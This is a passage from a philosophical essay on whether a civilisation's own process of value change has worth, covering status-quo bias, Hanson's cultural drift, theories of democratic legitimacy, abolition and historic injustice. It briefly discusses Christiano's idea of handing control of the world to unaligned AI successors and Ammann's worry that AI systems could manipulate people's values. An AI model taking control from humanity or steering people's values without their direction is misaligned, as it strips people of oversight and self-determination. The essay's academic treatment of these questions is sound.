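Suppose that a country's constitution is worth 100 and that any existing constitution gets an extra 10. Two replacements are available, worth 105 and 112. The people should adopt the one worth 112, because it is better by more than 10, and reject the one worth 105. But if a ruler imposes the one worth 105 anyway, it gets the extra 10, and the people should then keep it, because the one worth 112 is better by only 7. Looking back, they may even be glad that he imposed it, because they had 110 and now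 have 115.

Bader also asks whether there should be a matching bias against existing *bad* things. If so, people could go from bad to worse by steps that each look like an improvement. A cruel custom worth −100 would count as −110 because it exists, so they should replace it with one worth −105, which they should then replace with one worth −110, and so on. Without such a bias, someone has to explain why existence adds weight only to good things. This matters for cultures because every culture contains both good and bad things. In a passage that Pugh and colleagues quote, Cohen said he would not want to eliminate all of humanity's bad features, because they are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish, though this is easier to say about envy than about torture.

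Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to say that they have extra value. This view would resemble Nozick's side constraints, and it raises the same question of whether a culture can have such a status or only its members can.

The bias also has difficulty with restoration. In an example of Jacob Nebel's that Quigley discusses, someone has just replaced All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, with something slightly better, and Cohen could bring the old college back by pressing a button. Most conservatives would press it, but the bias favours keeping the replacement because it now exists. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted this result but considered it a shortcoming. Quigley thinks people have a reason to press the button as long as they remain attached to the old college. That seems right for a conquered people who want their old parliament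 back, and it also explains why their descendants may not want it two hundred years later.

Samuel Scheffler's work on tradition fits the process view better. *The Normativity of Tradition* (2010) suggests that traditions give people something like a home in time, because they connect what people do now with what others did before them and will do later. In an earlier essay on immigration, Scheffler argues that cultures can survive only by changing. A tradition of constitutional argument could outlast every constitution it produced, so someone who valued the tradition would have no reason to keep the latest constitution unchanged.

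On Scheffler's account, the people of 2400 have a reason to refuse the new culture, since nobody would be left to carry on what they and their ancestors had been doing. But that reason is strongest for people who took part in the old tradition, and by 2500 the new culture would have traditions of its own.

### Hanson on cultural drift

All this assumes that a culture's own development is worth trusting. The economist Robin Hanson thinks ours has probably been going wrong for over a century. In *Our Big Oops*, he treats culture as behaviour that people copy from each other, and attributes human progress to natural selection among cultures. Groups whose customs help them survive and multiply tend to spread, and others disappear. Hayek suggested something similar. Selection works only if cultures vary enough and face enough selection pressure, compared with how fast their environment changes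 and how fast customs change for reasons unrelated to selection.

Hanson thinks these conditions held three hundred years ago. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease. When one adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, national cultures have absorbed the peasant ones, and a single worldwide elite culture has largely absorbed the national ones. Wealth and peace now let badly adapted cultures survive. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, so customs go out of date quickly, and activists change them for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

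Technology and business practices still improve, because one firm can try something and others can copy it. Hanson worries about norms that are hard to change alone, especially those that affect how many children people have. When these norms move away from what helps a culture survive, he calls it *cultural drift*. Some of this drift is random, and some takes people back towards the habits of their forager ancestors, with more leisure and democracy and less work, war and religion.

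Hanson expects that if current trends continue, the world's population and economy will shrink, innovation will stop, and small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, will then take over. He says that such groups double every twenty years. At that rate, 400,000 people, roughly the present number of Amish in North America, would become 13 billion in three centuries. Replying to a reader, he accepted that this projection is naive and said he didn't think it very likely, only more likely than any other specific scenario.

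The forecast about innovation is also uncertain. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay by someone who had interviewed Hanson, notes that Hanson relies on economic models of innovation, including one by Charles Jones, who said that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd, who studies cultural evolution, thinks that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation depend less on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

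Another objection is that selection doesn't need whole peoples to die out. One of Hanson's readers points out that ideas spread from mind to mind, and gives the example of slavery, which lost support without many people dying. The American Civil War is an exception, but slavery ended peacefully in many other places. People can copy another society's customs within a generation if they can see that those customs work better. However, Hanson thinks the signs of status that guide copying are drifting too.

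It is also unclear who should see cultural drift as a problem. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* observes that when a better adapted culture replaces a poorly adapted one that dies out, natural selection is working as it should. What Hanson fears losing, such as liberal values and innovation, is valuable by the standards of the culture that would disappear. Hanson replies that this is reason enough to want to save it. Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop Christians from replacing it, he argues, and we should want to save ours. He adds that the fall of a culture this widespread would do great damage.

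Survival is an unreliable sign of good values, as it was in Hayek's version of the argument. Hanson himself lists less war among the things cultural drift may be bringing. He replies that a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything else it wants either, but this makes survival necessary for a good future, not sufficient.

Hanson (2024) raises a different problem for the process view in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, where he says that rapid changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason". If so, a civilisation's own development may contain very little reasoning. Imagine a third society with the same constitution as the other two, whose people adopted it without outside pressure or debate, by copying whatever fashionable people admired. Someone who values freedom from outside control should think this future as good as the first, while someone who values reasoning should think it no better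 than the ruler's. Hanson also says that when cultural evolution worked well, it worked through famine and conquest, which few people would value for their own sake.

### Our process or any civilisation's?

Even if a civilisation's development has final value, that might not give us a reason to favour our own. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a case that distinguishes having this value from giving us such a reason. He was asking which AI systems would be good successors to humanity even if they were not "aligned", meaning not trying to do what people want. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI.

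Christiano's candidate was a whole civilisation. People would run a simulation of Earth until evolution produced intelligent beings with a society slightly less mature than ours, then show them the real world and let them take over. He called this plan implausible, but took it seriously because of the golden rule. If every civilisation did the same, each would give up its own world and get another, and fewer would go extinct. To stop ruthless civilisations from taking advantage, people would hand over the world only to beings who would have done the same in their place.

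Christiano doubted that the value of such a civilisation would depend on small details of its history, such as whether its planets were 10% smaller than real ones. He still strongly preferred aligned AI, because it would leave people free to think longer before doing anything irreversible. He tentatively guessed that unaligned successors might recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align AI, though he said more thought could move this estimate to 0% or above 90%.

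A commenter replied that anyone willing to hand the universe over to the simulated civilisation must expect it to roughly share our values. If that is the only reason to hand it over, the civilisation's evolution and history matter only as evidence of what it will do. The commenter is surely right that values matter most here, since hardly anyone would give the universe to beings who had debated freely for a thousand years and chosen cruelty.

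But this shows only that a good process isn't enough. To find out whether process matters at all, we need to compare two possible successors whose values are equally close to ours. One developed those values through its own history, and the other had them written in by engineers. Anyone who prefers the first successor cares about process, even in beings who have no connection with us. I suspect this preference is weaker than the one most people have for their own descendants.

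If every civilisation's process is valuable, we have a reason not to interfere with others, but no special reason to keep ours going instead of theirs. If only our own process gives us a reason to keep it going, that reason is like the ones we get from Cohen's personal ties or an old family house. The simulated beings would have an equally good reason to favour their own process, and somebody with no connection to either would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

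It is also hard to say what would make a very distant future ours. In reply to the worry that AI systems pursuing the good might create an alien world, Forethought points out that values will change dramatically over long periods anyway. A future might count as ours if each generation learns from the one before and changes only part of what it learns, as people did in Quebec. But after a million years of small changes, our descendants might be stranger to us than Christiano's simulated civilisation would be today.

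## What makes a process legitimate?

A culture can change almost beyond recognition over a few generations without giving anyone grounds to complain, yet even a small change can be an outrage if someone forces it on people. A defender of the process view has to explain the difference. Political philosophers have mostly discussed legitimacy in connection with laws and votes, where people know roughly what they want and disagree with one another. Legitimacy is harder to explain when the process changes what people want.

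### Results or procedures

Some philosophers think that only results can make a process legitimate. Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, takes his principle from a play by Bertolt Brecht, in which a character says that things belong to the people who are good for them. Applying this to politics, Arneson argues that people have a right to a share of power only to the extent that giving it to them leads to the best consequences overall. He thinks it is as wrong to say that everyone is born with a right to an equal say as it is to say that nobles are born with a right to rule.

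A vote, like a noble's claim to rule, involves power over other people, though only a small amount, because the laws that a majority passes bind everyone. Arneson can reasonably ask what entitles anybody to that power, even though the comparison may seem unfair to someone who wants an equal say only to avoid being ruled.

This view, *instrumentalism*, often favours democracy, and Arneson calls himself a democrat. But Arneson (2019) points out in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* that we always have to compare a government with the alternatives. To justify an undemocratic government for Canada, we would only have to show that it would do slightly better than anything else Canadians could adopt, not that it would govern well. On this view, the benevolent ruler's power is legitimate if no other available arrangement would have had better results.

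Peter's *Public Reason* describes the opposite view, *pure proceduralism*, which holds that a democratic decision is legitimate if it results from an appropriately justified process, regardless of the decision's quality. The usual argument is that people disagree too deeply about justice to share any standard for judging results. Jeremy Waldron makes an argument of this kind in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). In a passage quoted in Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002), Waldron says that majority voting respects people by giving equal weight to each person's view.

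Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, argues that this position is unstable, because Waldron seems to accept three claims that can't all be true:

- Political power is legitimate only if it has some basis that nobody can reasonably object to.
- People can reasonably object to any view about justice, fairness or legitimacy.
- Laws are legitimate when a fair majority vote produces them.

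If the first two claims are true, people can reasonably object to majority rule itself, so no government is legitimate. Waldron replies that the first claim applies only to the duty to obey, so people who reasonably reject majority rule might have no duty to obey its laws, but the state may still enforce them. Estlund answers that if the state may do that, it could have enforced the best laws without asking anyone to vote.

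Estlund recommends weakening the second claim. Some objections to majority rule have to count as unreasonable, even though the people who make them are neither crazy nor vicious. This is uncomfortable, since everyone will be tempted to call their opponents' objections unreasonable. But he seems right that anyone who accepts the first claim and thinks some government is legitimate has to dismiss a few sincere objections. The same applies to anyone who thinks a civilisation's own process can settle its future, because some members will sincerely object to the process.

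### Why not toss a coin?

Estlund has another objection, which applies even if everyone agrees that the procedure should be fair. *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* says that if two people want different things, nothing could be fairer than tossing a coin. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) adds that a coin would also be much cheaper than an election. Hardly anyone would accept laws made this way, so voting must have some advantage besides fairness.

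Adding public debate doesn't solve the problem. Citizens could debate for as long as they liked and then choose at random among the options that still had at least one supporter, and this would be as fair as a vote. Estlund points out that valuing debate because it gives good reasons more influence over the decision means judging reasons, and therefore results, by a standard independent of the procedure.

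Waldron had anticipated a version of the challenge in which officials draw one ballot at random and adopt that voter's choice. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, calls this "lottery voting" and argues that it is democratic because everyone has an equal chance to influence the outcome. Waldron thought majority rule showed more respect because it gave each vote a greater chance of deciding the matter.

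We can check this with some arithmetic. In a majority vote between two options, your vote is decisive only if everyone else splits evenly. Suppose there are *n* voters, where *n* is odd, and each of the others independently votes for the first option with probability *p*. The chance that your vote decides the matter is

$$\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\,p^{(n-1)/2}(1-p)^{(n-1)/2}$$

In a lottery it is simply 1/*n*.

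| Chance that your vote decides | 3 voters, *p* = 50% | 101 voters, *p* = 50% | 101 voters, *p* = 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50% | 8% | 0.07% |
| Lottery voting | 33% | 1% | 1% |
| Coin toss | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So Waldron is right when opinion is evenly divided, but when it is lopsided, the lottery gives each voter a better chance of being decisive. Estlund grants the mathematics but doesn't see why that chance should matter. A coin toss favours nobody, even though it gives nobody any chance of deciding. And if we wanted each legislator to have the greatest possible chance of being decisive, we should make legislatures tiny.

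Waldron returned to the question in *Five to Four*, an essay about why courts decide cases by bare majorities. When his colleagues say that majority voting is efficient, he replies that tossing a coin would be quicker. When they object that a coin would be unfair or would ignore the merits, he asks exactly how counting votes does better. He doubts that five expert judges are more likely to be right than the four who disagree. He does think voting has the practical advantage that a majority usually lasts for a while without being permanent, whereas a second coin toss might immediately reverse the first. But he thinks a legitimate procedure also has to give the losing side a reason to accept the decision while still believing it is wrong.

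The political philosophers Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) and Niko Kolodny look for this reason in people's equal standing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christiano thinks that only a democracy publicly treats people as equals. In *Replies*, Kolodny describes a "complaint against inferiority", which people can have when others have more power, authority or unearned regard than they do.

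This explains what might be wrong with the benevolent ruler even if he never makes a mistake, since he can decide for his subjects but they can't decide for him. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with deciding by coin toss. As Arneson notes, people who all lack influence are not inferior to one another, so a random decision satisfies Kolodny's ideal. Viehoff also defends democracy on grounds of equality, and he accepts in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that coin tosses and lotteries uphold political equality too.

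Perhaps people are entitled to a hearing as well as to equality. Parents who toss a coin to decide where the family will live treat their children equally but don't listen to any of them. If listening matters because the children may know something useful, it matters for its results. A proceduralist has to say that ignoring people is insulting even when they have nothing useful to add. That is plausible for children who care where they live, but it is less clear that each voter in a large electorate gets much of a hearing.

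Kolodny could also appeal to both equality and results. According to Arneson, Kolodny finds it plausible that equality rules out giving some people more power than others, and that democracy is then preferable to the remaining options, including a coin flip, because of its results. This is probably the best reply to Estlund, but Kolodny would be conceding Estlund's point that fairness isn't enough.

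Arneson also doubts that equal votes protect people from inferiority. He imagines the Protestant majority in mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland passing laws that subordinate Catholics in many ways while leaving every Catholic free to vote and campaign. A dictator who cared about equality might leave people more equal to one another, though not to him. A defender of Kolodny can answer that the dictator's subjects would be equals only as long as he liked. But Catholics in Arneson's example might still reasonably prefer the dictator.

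Kolodny's complaint is about how people stand in relation to one another. By 2500 the benevolent ruler is dead, and the people living under his constitution are no longer inferior to him or anyone else.

### Juries and experts

Estlund's own view is *epistemic proceduralism*, which holds that a law is legitimate because it comes from a procedure that tends to produce good decisions, even if this particular law is a mistake. His model is a jury trial. A jailer shouldn't free a convicted prisoner even if he believes the prisoner is innocent. But the jailer has this duty only because evidence, cross-examination and the jury's discussion make trials much more reliable than chance. If courts secretly decided guilt at random, it is hard to see why a jailer who found out should respect the verdict.

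Although Estlund thinks reliability matters, he denies that expertise alone entitles anyone to rule. He grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but asks, "what makes you boss?" If knowledge were enough and one religion were true, its followers would be entitled to rule over everyone who sincerely doubted it. So Estlund requires a procedure whose reliability is acceptable from every "qualified" point of view, a category that excludes Nazis, for example. Democracy has to be better than chance and the best of the procedures that meet this requirement, but it doesn't have to be the most reliable procedure of all.

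People accept doctors' verdicts, but Estlund says a doctor's right to treat them comes mainly from their consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so he relies on *normative consent*, the idea that an authority can bind you as if you had accepted it when refusing would have been morally wrong. For example, if your neighbours set up a decent jury system where there had been no courts, you would be wrong to refuse to recognise it.

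Estlund thinks that reasonable citizens may refuse to hand over their moral judgement on important questions, even to a benevolent ruler who has passed every test anyone has set him. He also thinks that nobody can rule on grounds of wisdom unless all reasonable citizens accept that he is wise. If they all came to accept the benevolent ruler's wisdom, this objection to his rule would disappear.

Epistemic proceduralism is harder to apply to a whole civilisation's values than to trials, because it is hard to tell when values have gone wrong. Estlund might reply that a civilisation only has to do better than chance, which is easy, since a random choice among all possible values would usually be terrible. But then nearly any tradition, council or dictator would pass, and legitimacy would depend almost entirely on whether everyone qualified can accept the procedure.

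### When the process changes what people want

These theories mostly assume that people already have views, which the procedure combines or corrects. If a ruler wants to change what his subjects value, it isn't clear whose agreement he needs. They might refuse beforehand and be grateful afterwards, but their refusal would come from values they later lose, and their gratitude would result from what he did to them. If later approval were enough, he could justify any change thorough enough to make them approve of it. But hardly any parent could legitimately raise a child if approval had to come first.

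Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives one reason to distrust later approval. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such a preference *adaptive*, meaning that the fox's options shape what he wants without his noticing. A Stoic who trains himself to want less is different, because he knows what he is doing and has chosen to do it.

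Adaptive preferences can look like learning. Someone who moves from the country to a city may come to prefer city life. If she has learned what the city offers, she will probably still prefer it after moving back. If her preferences simply follow her circumstances, she will soon prefer the country again. Moving back is an imperfect test, because a habit can also survive a move, and it is hard to run on a whole population. The ruler's people may like their constitution only because it is the one they have, and the same may be true of the people whose ancestors argued for theirs.

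Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) explains how somebody can rationally pursue a value before she has it. A student might take a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. She can't yet see what other people find in it, so she isn't acting on a full appreciation of its value. Nor is she doing it just to impress her friends, or she would be satisfied with learning to fake it. Callard calls the student's reasons *proleptic*. The student recognises that they are inadequate and hopes to replace them with better ones as she learns. If she succeeds, her love of music will be partly her own work, which it wouldn't be if a surgeon had given it to her while she slept.

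Two centuries of constitutional argument seem more like the music class than the operation, at least for those who took part. But Callard's student has teachers who already love music and some idea of what she is aiming at, while a civilisation often has neither. For example, most people in Britain in 1700 were not trying to become people who would find slavery abhorrent.

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, built on Callard's work in a 2023 series of essays about what makes a change in values legitimate. She tentatively suggested that legitimacy depends on how much people direct the change themselves. She worried that AI systems could cause illegitimate changes, for example by making people's tastes easier to predict, but could also prevent legitimate ones by holding people to the values they already have. So if people sometimes need outside influence to learn, it isn't enough to forbid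 AI systems from influencing anyone's values.

One difficulty for Ammann's suggestion is that recruits to a cult may work hard at changing themselves. She could reply that they aren't really directing the change if the cult controls what they read and whom they meet. But everyone's ability to direct later changes depends on an upbringing they didn't direct, so self-direction has to be a matter of degree.

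The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Reading it might amount to brainwashing, or it might show you a more compelling way to live. After reading it you would take the second view, but you would expect that whether or not the novel had brainwashed you.

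Carlsmith considers whether we can identify brainwashing by asking if the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. An orator who could have convinced you of anything hasn't given you much reason to believe what he said. But people love their home towns and families, and would have loved different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. If this made an attachment illegitimate, hardly anyone would have a legitimate one. The novel, by contrast, passes the test, because a different story would not have made you an egoist. But it might still be a kind of brainwashing that depends on saying exactly the right thing.

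We could ask instead whether people would keep their new values after learning how they got them. This test works better for home towns. People who know they love a place because they grew up there usually go on loving it, while someone who learned that a hypnotist had made her love it might have second thoughts. But the egoists also pass this test, because they know they got their values from a novel and are happy about it.

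### Abolition in the British Empire

Four criteria seem plausible for both laws and values. A legitimate process should include the people it affects, avoid force and deception, respond to reasons, and leave people room to contest and reverse the result. The abolition of slavery in the British Empire is a useful test because both the law and people's views of what was right changed. It is also a slightly risky test, because almost everyone now approves of the result, which makes it tempting to adjust the criteria until abolition meets them.

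Parliament excluded nearly everyone the decision affected. Planters held about 800,000 people in slavery, none of whom could vote. Even after the reform of 1832, no women and only about one in five British men could vote. But people without votes took part in other ways. In 1833 about 187,000 women signed a single petition against slavery. Olaudah Equiano and Mary Prince, who had both lived in slavery, published accounts of their lives. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled at the end of 1831, which made slavery look much harder to maintain.

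The exclusion still affected the law's terms. Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Most of those people had to keep working for their former owners, largely without pay, until 1838. If they had been able to vote on the law, they would hardly have agreed to these terms.

The abolitionists also used some deception. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen and his ally William Wilberforce promoted a law that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. They presented it as a measure against Britain's enemies in the war with France and kept quiet about how much of the slave trade it would end. After Parliament banned the rest of the British trade in 1807, the Royal Navy seized slave ships. Colonial assemblies complained that Parliament had no right to interfere in their internal affairs. Parliament was overriding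 their self-government, but the assemblies represented slave owners, who used force every day. If a legitimate process could never use force, it could not stop people who already ruled by force.

Historians disagree about how much moral arguments influenced the process that ended British slavery. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery when it no longer suited British economic interests. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it, which makes it more plausible that moral arguments mattered.

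Much of the campaign appealed to emotion. Josiah Wedgwood's factory made medallions of a kneeling man in chains, with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" Such appeals can bypass people's judgement, but this one drew attention to an excellent reason for ending slavery. It also does well on Carlsmith's test, because a medallion defending slavery would probably not have moved the same people.

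Being able to reverse a decision usually protects people from mistakes, but it can also be disastrous. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. It would be strange to call the abolition more legitimate because he could reverse it.

People's ability to contest a decision seems more important. Meinard and Tsoukiàs argue that people who want to justify a recommendation have to seek out as many and as varied counterarguments as they can. They mention a study from around 1970 on where to put New York's fire stations, which succeeded technically but provoked fights with politicians and trade unions. Slavery does far worse by this standard, since enslaved people could be whipped or sold for objecting. Abolition made it easier for them and their children to object to later decisions, including the terms of abolition itself.

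If a process had to meet all four criteria in full to be legitimate, abolition would be illegitimate, which is very hard to believe. One reply is that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that abolition was much more legitimate than the system it replaced. Another is that stopping people from holding slaves doesn't require a legitimate process, because slave owners never had a right to decide the matter. The second reply seems better for slavery itself, but it doesn't justify the compensation or the years of forced work, which Parliament imposed on people it hadn't consulted. The benevolent ruler could also use the second reply if the institutions he replaced were bad enough.

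### No clean histories

No existing civilisation does well by these criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume objected to consent theories of government by arguing that almost all states began in violence. Conquerors also spread many of the languages and religions that people now think of as their own. If a future can have the value of a good process only when its whole history meets these criteria, no future we can reach will have that value.

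Allen Buchanan requires that new states not come about through usurpation. This is a sensible rule for deciding which new states to recognise, and it avoids condemning every old one. But we still need an explanation of why an old usurpation should matter less than a recent one.

Nozick's answer is that if people got their property unjustly, we should estimate what would have happened without the injustice and try to bring about that distribution. Since we often don't know enough to do this, he considers a rough rule of organising society so that the worst-off group does as well as possible, because the victims of past injustice and their descendants are especially likely to be in it. Although he otherwise defends a minimal state, he allows that past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive one for a while.

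Waldron raises a problem for this approach in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992). If settlers had never taken a Māori tribe's land, the tribe might have kept it, sold it or given it away. We might be able to guess which, but, as in Rawls's gambling case, a guess about what people would have chosen doesn't have the authority of a choice they actually made.

The problem is worse for values than for land. Nobody knows what people in Mexico would believe today if Spain had never conquered it. If a historian worked it out and persuaded the government to teach those beliefs in schools, this would be a further imposition on the process view, because the beliefs would come from the historian's calculation and not from people's own thinking. The government could return stolen objects or support a language earlier governments had suppressed, but it couldn't supply the history through which people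 would have reached those beliefs themselves.

Waldron also argues that a change in circumstances can supersede an injustice. In his example, several groups live on a savanna, each with its own waterhole and plenty of water. One group starts using another's waterhole without permission, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up the first group's own waterhole. The other group now has a duty to share, so the first group's use of the second waterhole has become fair. Waldron suggests that something similar may have happened on some colonised land, which is now home to millions of people who have nowhere else to go.

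Time alone doesn't supersede an injustice, and fairness now may still require giving a great deal back. Waldron discusses the worry that people who have taken something will hold on to it and hope that circumstances change. But if we reject supersession altogether, we may have to say that people born centuries after an injustice can never have a just claim to the place they live in.

A defender of the process view probably needs something like supersession, because otherwise no actual civilisation could have a legitimate future. But if supersession applies to New Zealand, it is hard to see why it wouldn't apply to the benevolent ruler's people. By 2500 everyone he overrode has died, and the people living under his constitution have built their lives around it and are free to change it. The defender can still say that the ruler wronged the people of his own time, and that nobody may copy him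 in the hope that later generations will stop objecting.

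## Must we accept a legitimate result we think bad?

A process can meet every reasonable standard of legitimacy and still produce a bad result. Anyone who thinks legitimacy matters in itself has to say what obligations people have when this happens, because a defender of the outcome view will already accept the good results.

Accepting a result can mean several things. Someone who loses a vote on a new tax might change her mind about the tax, or she might pay it while still thinking it unjust. A foreigner who thinks it unjust doesn't have to pay, but he probably shouldn't try to stop the government from collecting it.

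### Raz on authority

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a *theoretical authority* gives people reasons to believe something, while a *practical authority* gives them reasons to do something. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe you have the disease. A 55 mph speed limit is a reason to drive no faster, even if you are sure 60 would be just as safe.

People can defer to a vote as evidence or as an authority. If the voters meet Condorcet's conditions, finding yourself in the minority is evidence that you were wrong, and you should become less confident. But if the vote has practical authority, you have to comply even when you have excellent reasons to think the majority is mistaken. The first kind of deference fits easily with the outcome view, but the second is harder to explain.

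The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain why we might have to accept a legitimate result we think bad without giving procedures any value of their own. *The Problem of Authority* asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Raz's answer, the *service conception*, is that authorities help people do what they already have reason to do. For example, you already have a reason to pay a fair share towards roads and hospitals, and the government works out what that share is. According to his *normal justification thesis*, someone has authority over you if following their directives is likely to be a more reliable way for you to do what you have reason to do than relying on your own judgement.

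Raz also claims that authoritative directives replace the reasons they rest on. Suppose two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who considers their arguments and makes a decision. If the two people then weigh those arguments again and add the decision as one more reason, they count the same arguments twice. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz as saying that the decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends".

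Some arithmetic makes this more plausible. Suppose a regulator is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions about drug safety and you are right about 70%. You will be right 90% of the time if you always follow the regulator, but 70% of the time if you follow it only when you agree with it, because then you are always following your own judgement.

But this doesn't show that you should stop weighing your own opinion. If you and the regulator make mistakes independently, then when you disagree, the probability that the regulator is right is

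$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 79\%$$

You would side with the regulator after weighing both opinions. But if you get this kind of question right 95% of the time, the probability that the regulator is right falls to about 32%, so you should trust yourself. On this view the directive is strong evidence, but it doesn't replace your own judgment. Raz replies that people should make exceptions only in clear cases, because reopening every case would bring back the mistakes they were trying to avoid. He also accepts that authority varies from person to person, so an expert pharmacologist may not be bound by the regulator's advice. And many directives don't work as evidence. For example, a law that tells everyone to drive on the left gives people a reason to do so because it coordinates them.

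Raz's normal justification thesis seems to give authority to the wrong people in some cases. Thomas Christiano adapts an example from Bernard Williams. In Christiano's version, the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he knows he would be worse at it than anyone else they could find. He can best slow weapons production by doing what the Nazis tell him, so the thesis implies that they have authority over him. Some of Raz's defenders respond by adding conditions, such as that an authority must be trustworthy.

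The benevolent ruler in the matched futures would easily meet the normal justification thesis. But Raz makes an exception when it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, government psychologists might be able to direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose, but it would still be better for him to choose his own. So Raz can say that the ruler has authority over drug safety and traffic, but not over what his people should value. However, this exception assumes that deciding for oneself matters more than the result in such cases, and a defender of the outcome view will want an argument for that assumption.

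Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but the condition has the attractive consequence that a ruler whose wisdom nobody could check would have no authority, however wise he was.

### Wollheim's paradox

Many democrats think they should respect a vote even when they doubt that the majority is wise. In 1962 the British philosopher Richard Wollheim argued that this seems to commit them to a contradiction. He imagined democracy as a machine that takes in citizens' choices and produces a decision. One citizen believes that:

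1. Policy A ought to be enacted.
2. The policy that the majority chooses ought to be enacted.

The majority then chooses policy B, which is incompatible with A. She now seems to believe both that A ought to be enacted and that B ought to be.

González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, sorts the possible solutions into three kinds. One is to say that the outvoted voter wanted A only if most people agreed, so she can now support B wholeheartedly. This isn't irrational, but it can't be true of everyone. He gives the example of Mary, who distrusts her own taste and votes for whatever dish she expects her friends to order. If all her friends do the same, there is no majority preference for any of them to follow. This solution also doesn't describe the many voters who keep demonstrating against a law while obeying it.

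Another solution is to say that she doesn't really believe B ought to be enacted. She goes along with it to avoid punishment, or because she thinks widespread disobedience would be worse than a bad law. But suppose she is counting the ballots alone and could change the result without anyone finding out. If her reasons for accepting B are only prudential, they give her no reason not to change it. González-Ricoy thinks that real democrats would hesitate even if they could get their way. He quotes Arneson, who accepts that someone who can put the correct view into effect should do so.

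The remaining solution is that she can consistently believe both. Wollheim suggested this himself. He distinguished "direct" principles, which judge actions by what they are like, from "oblique" ones, which judge them by something like who chose them. *Wollheim's paradox of democracy* (1967) proposed that the voter is answering two different questions. In a similar idea that Waldron developed later, A is her answer to which policy is just, and B is her answer to what to do given that people disagree about that.

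People do think this way. When the Egyptian army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013, some Egyptians who had opposed his policies may still have opposed the coup. González-Ricoy quotes a demonstrator in Cairo who said the protests were about the polls and democracy, and had nothing to do with Morsi or Islam.

This solution removes the contradiction but leaves open which belief the ballot counter should act on. González-Ricoy offers several reasons to respect the vote, besides the fact that reasonable people disagree. One is that imposing a policy on fellow citizens for their own good would be paternalistic. Another is that a political community has a right to make its own mistakes, because its choices shape what sort of community it is. He argues that for some of these choices, an outsider can't say beforehand what would be best, because that depends partly on who makes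 the choice.

A collective right to do wrong is stranger than an individual one, because a majority that passes an unjust tax law usually makes somebody else poorer, while a man who wastes his own money makes himself poorer. González-Ricoy therefore accepts that other considerations can outweigh the collective right, especially when the mistake is very bad or falls on people with no say in the decision, such as children. He also applies the right only to decisions that affect only members of the community, which excludes declarations of war and climate policy. These limits are sensible, but they greatly weaken the right for decisions about the distant future, since nearly everyone those decisions affect has no vote.

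### Non-intervention

An outsider has no vote to lose and no duty to obey, so for him the question is whether to interfere. Mill discussed it in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, an 1859 essay reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*. He begins by praising a country, evidently Britain, whose declared policy is to let other nations alone, though it also mediates in civil wars and tries to end the slave trade. (Indians might have described British policy differently.)

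Mill argued that foreigners should usually not free a people from its own rulers. He thought people learn to value and defend freedom by struggling for it, so they will probably lose it if someone else hands it to them. This argument depends on results, so it doesn't apply where a gift of freedom would last. Mill made exceptions for civil wars that neither side could win and for countries where another foreign power had already stepped in. He thought Britain would have been right to stop Russia from helping Austria crush the Hungarian revolution in 1849. He also denied that the principle protected peoples he considered barbarians, a category that included much of the British Empire's population.

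In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer turned Mill's argument into one about rights. He thinks the members of a community have a right to work out their own political life, even if they end up with an oppressive government. They may be entitled to rebel against it, but foreigners generally have to treat it as legitimate, because they know too little about its relationship with its people and because the matter isn't theirs to settle. Walzer allows outsiders to help a distinct people fight for independence, to counter another power's intervention, and to stop massacre or enslavement.

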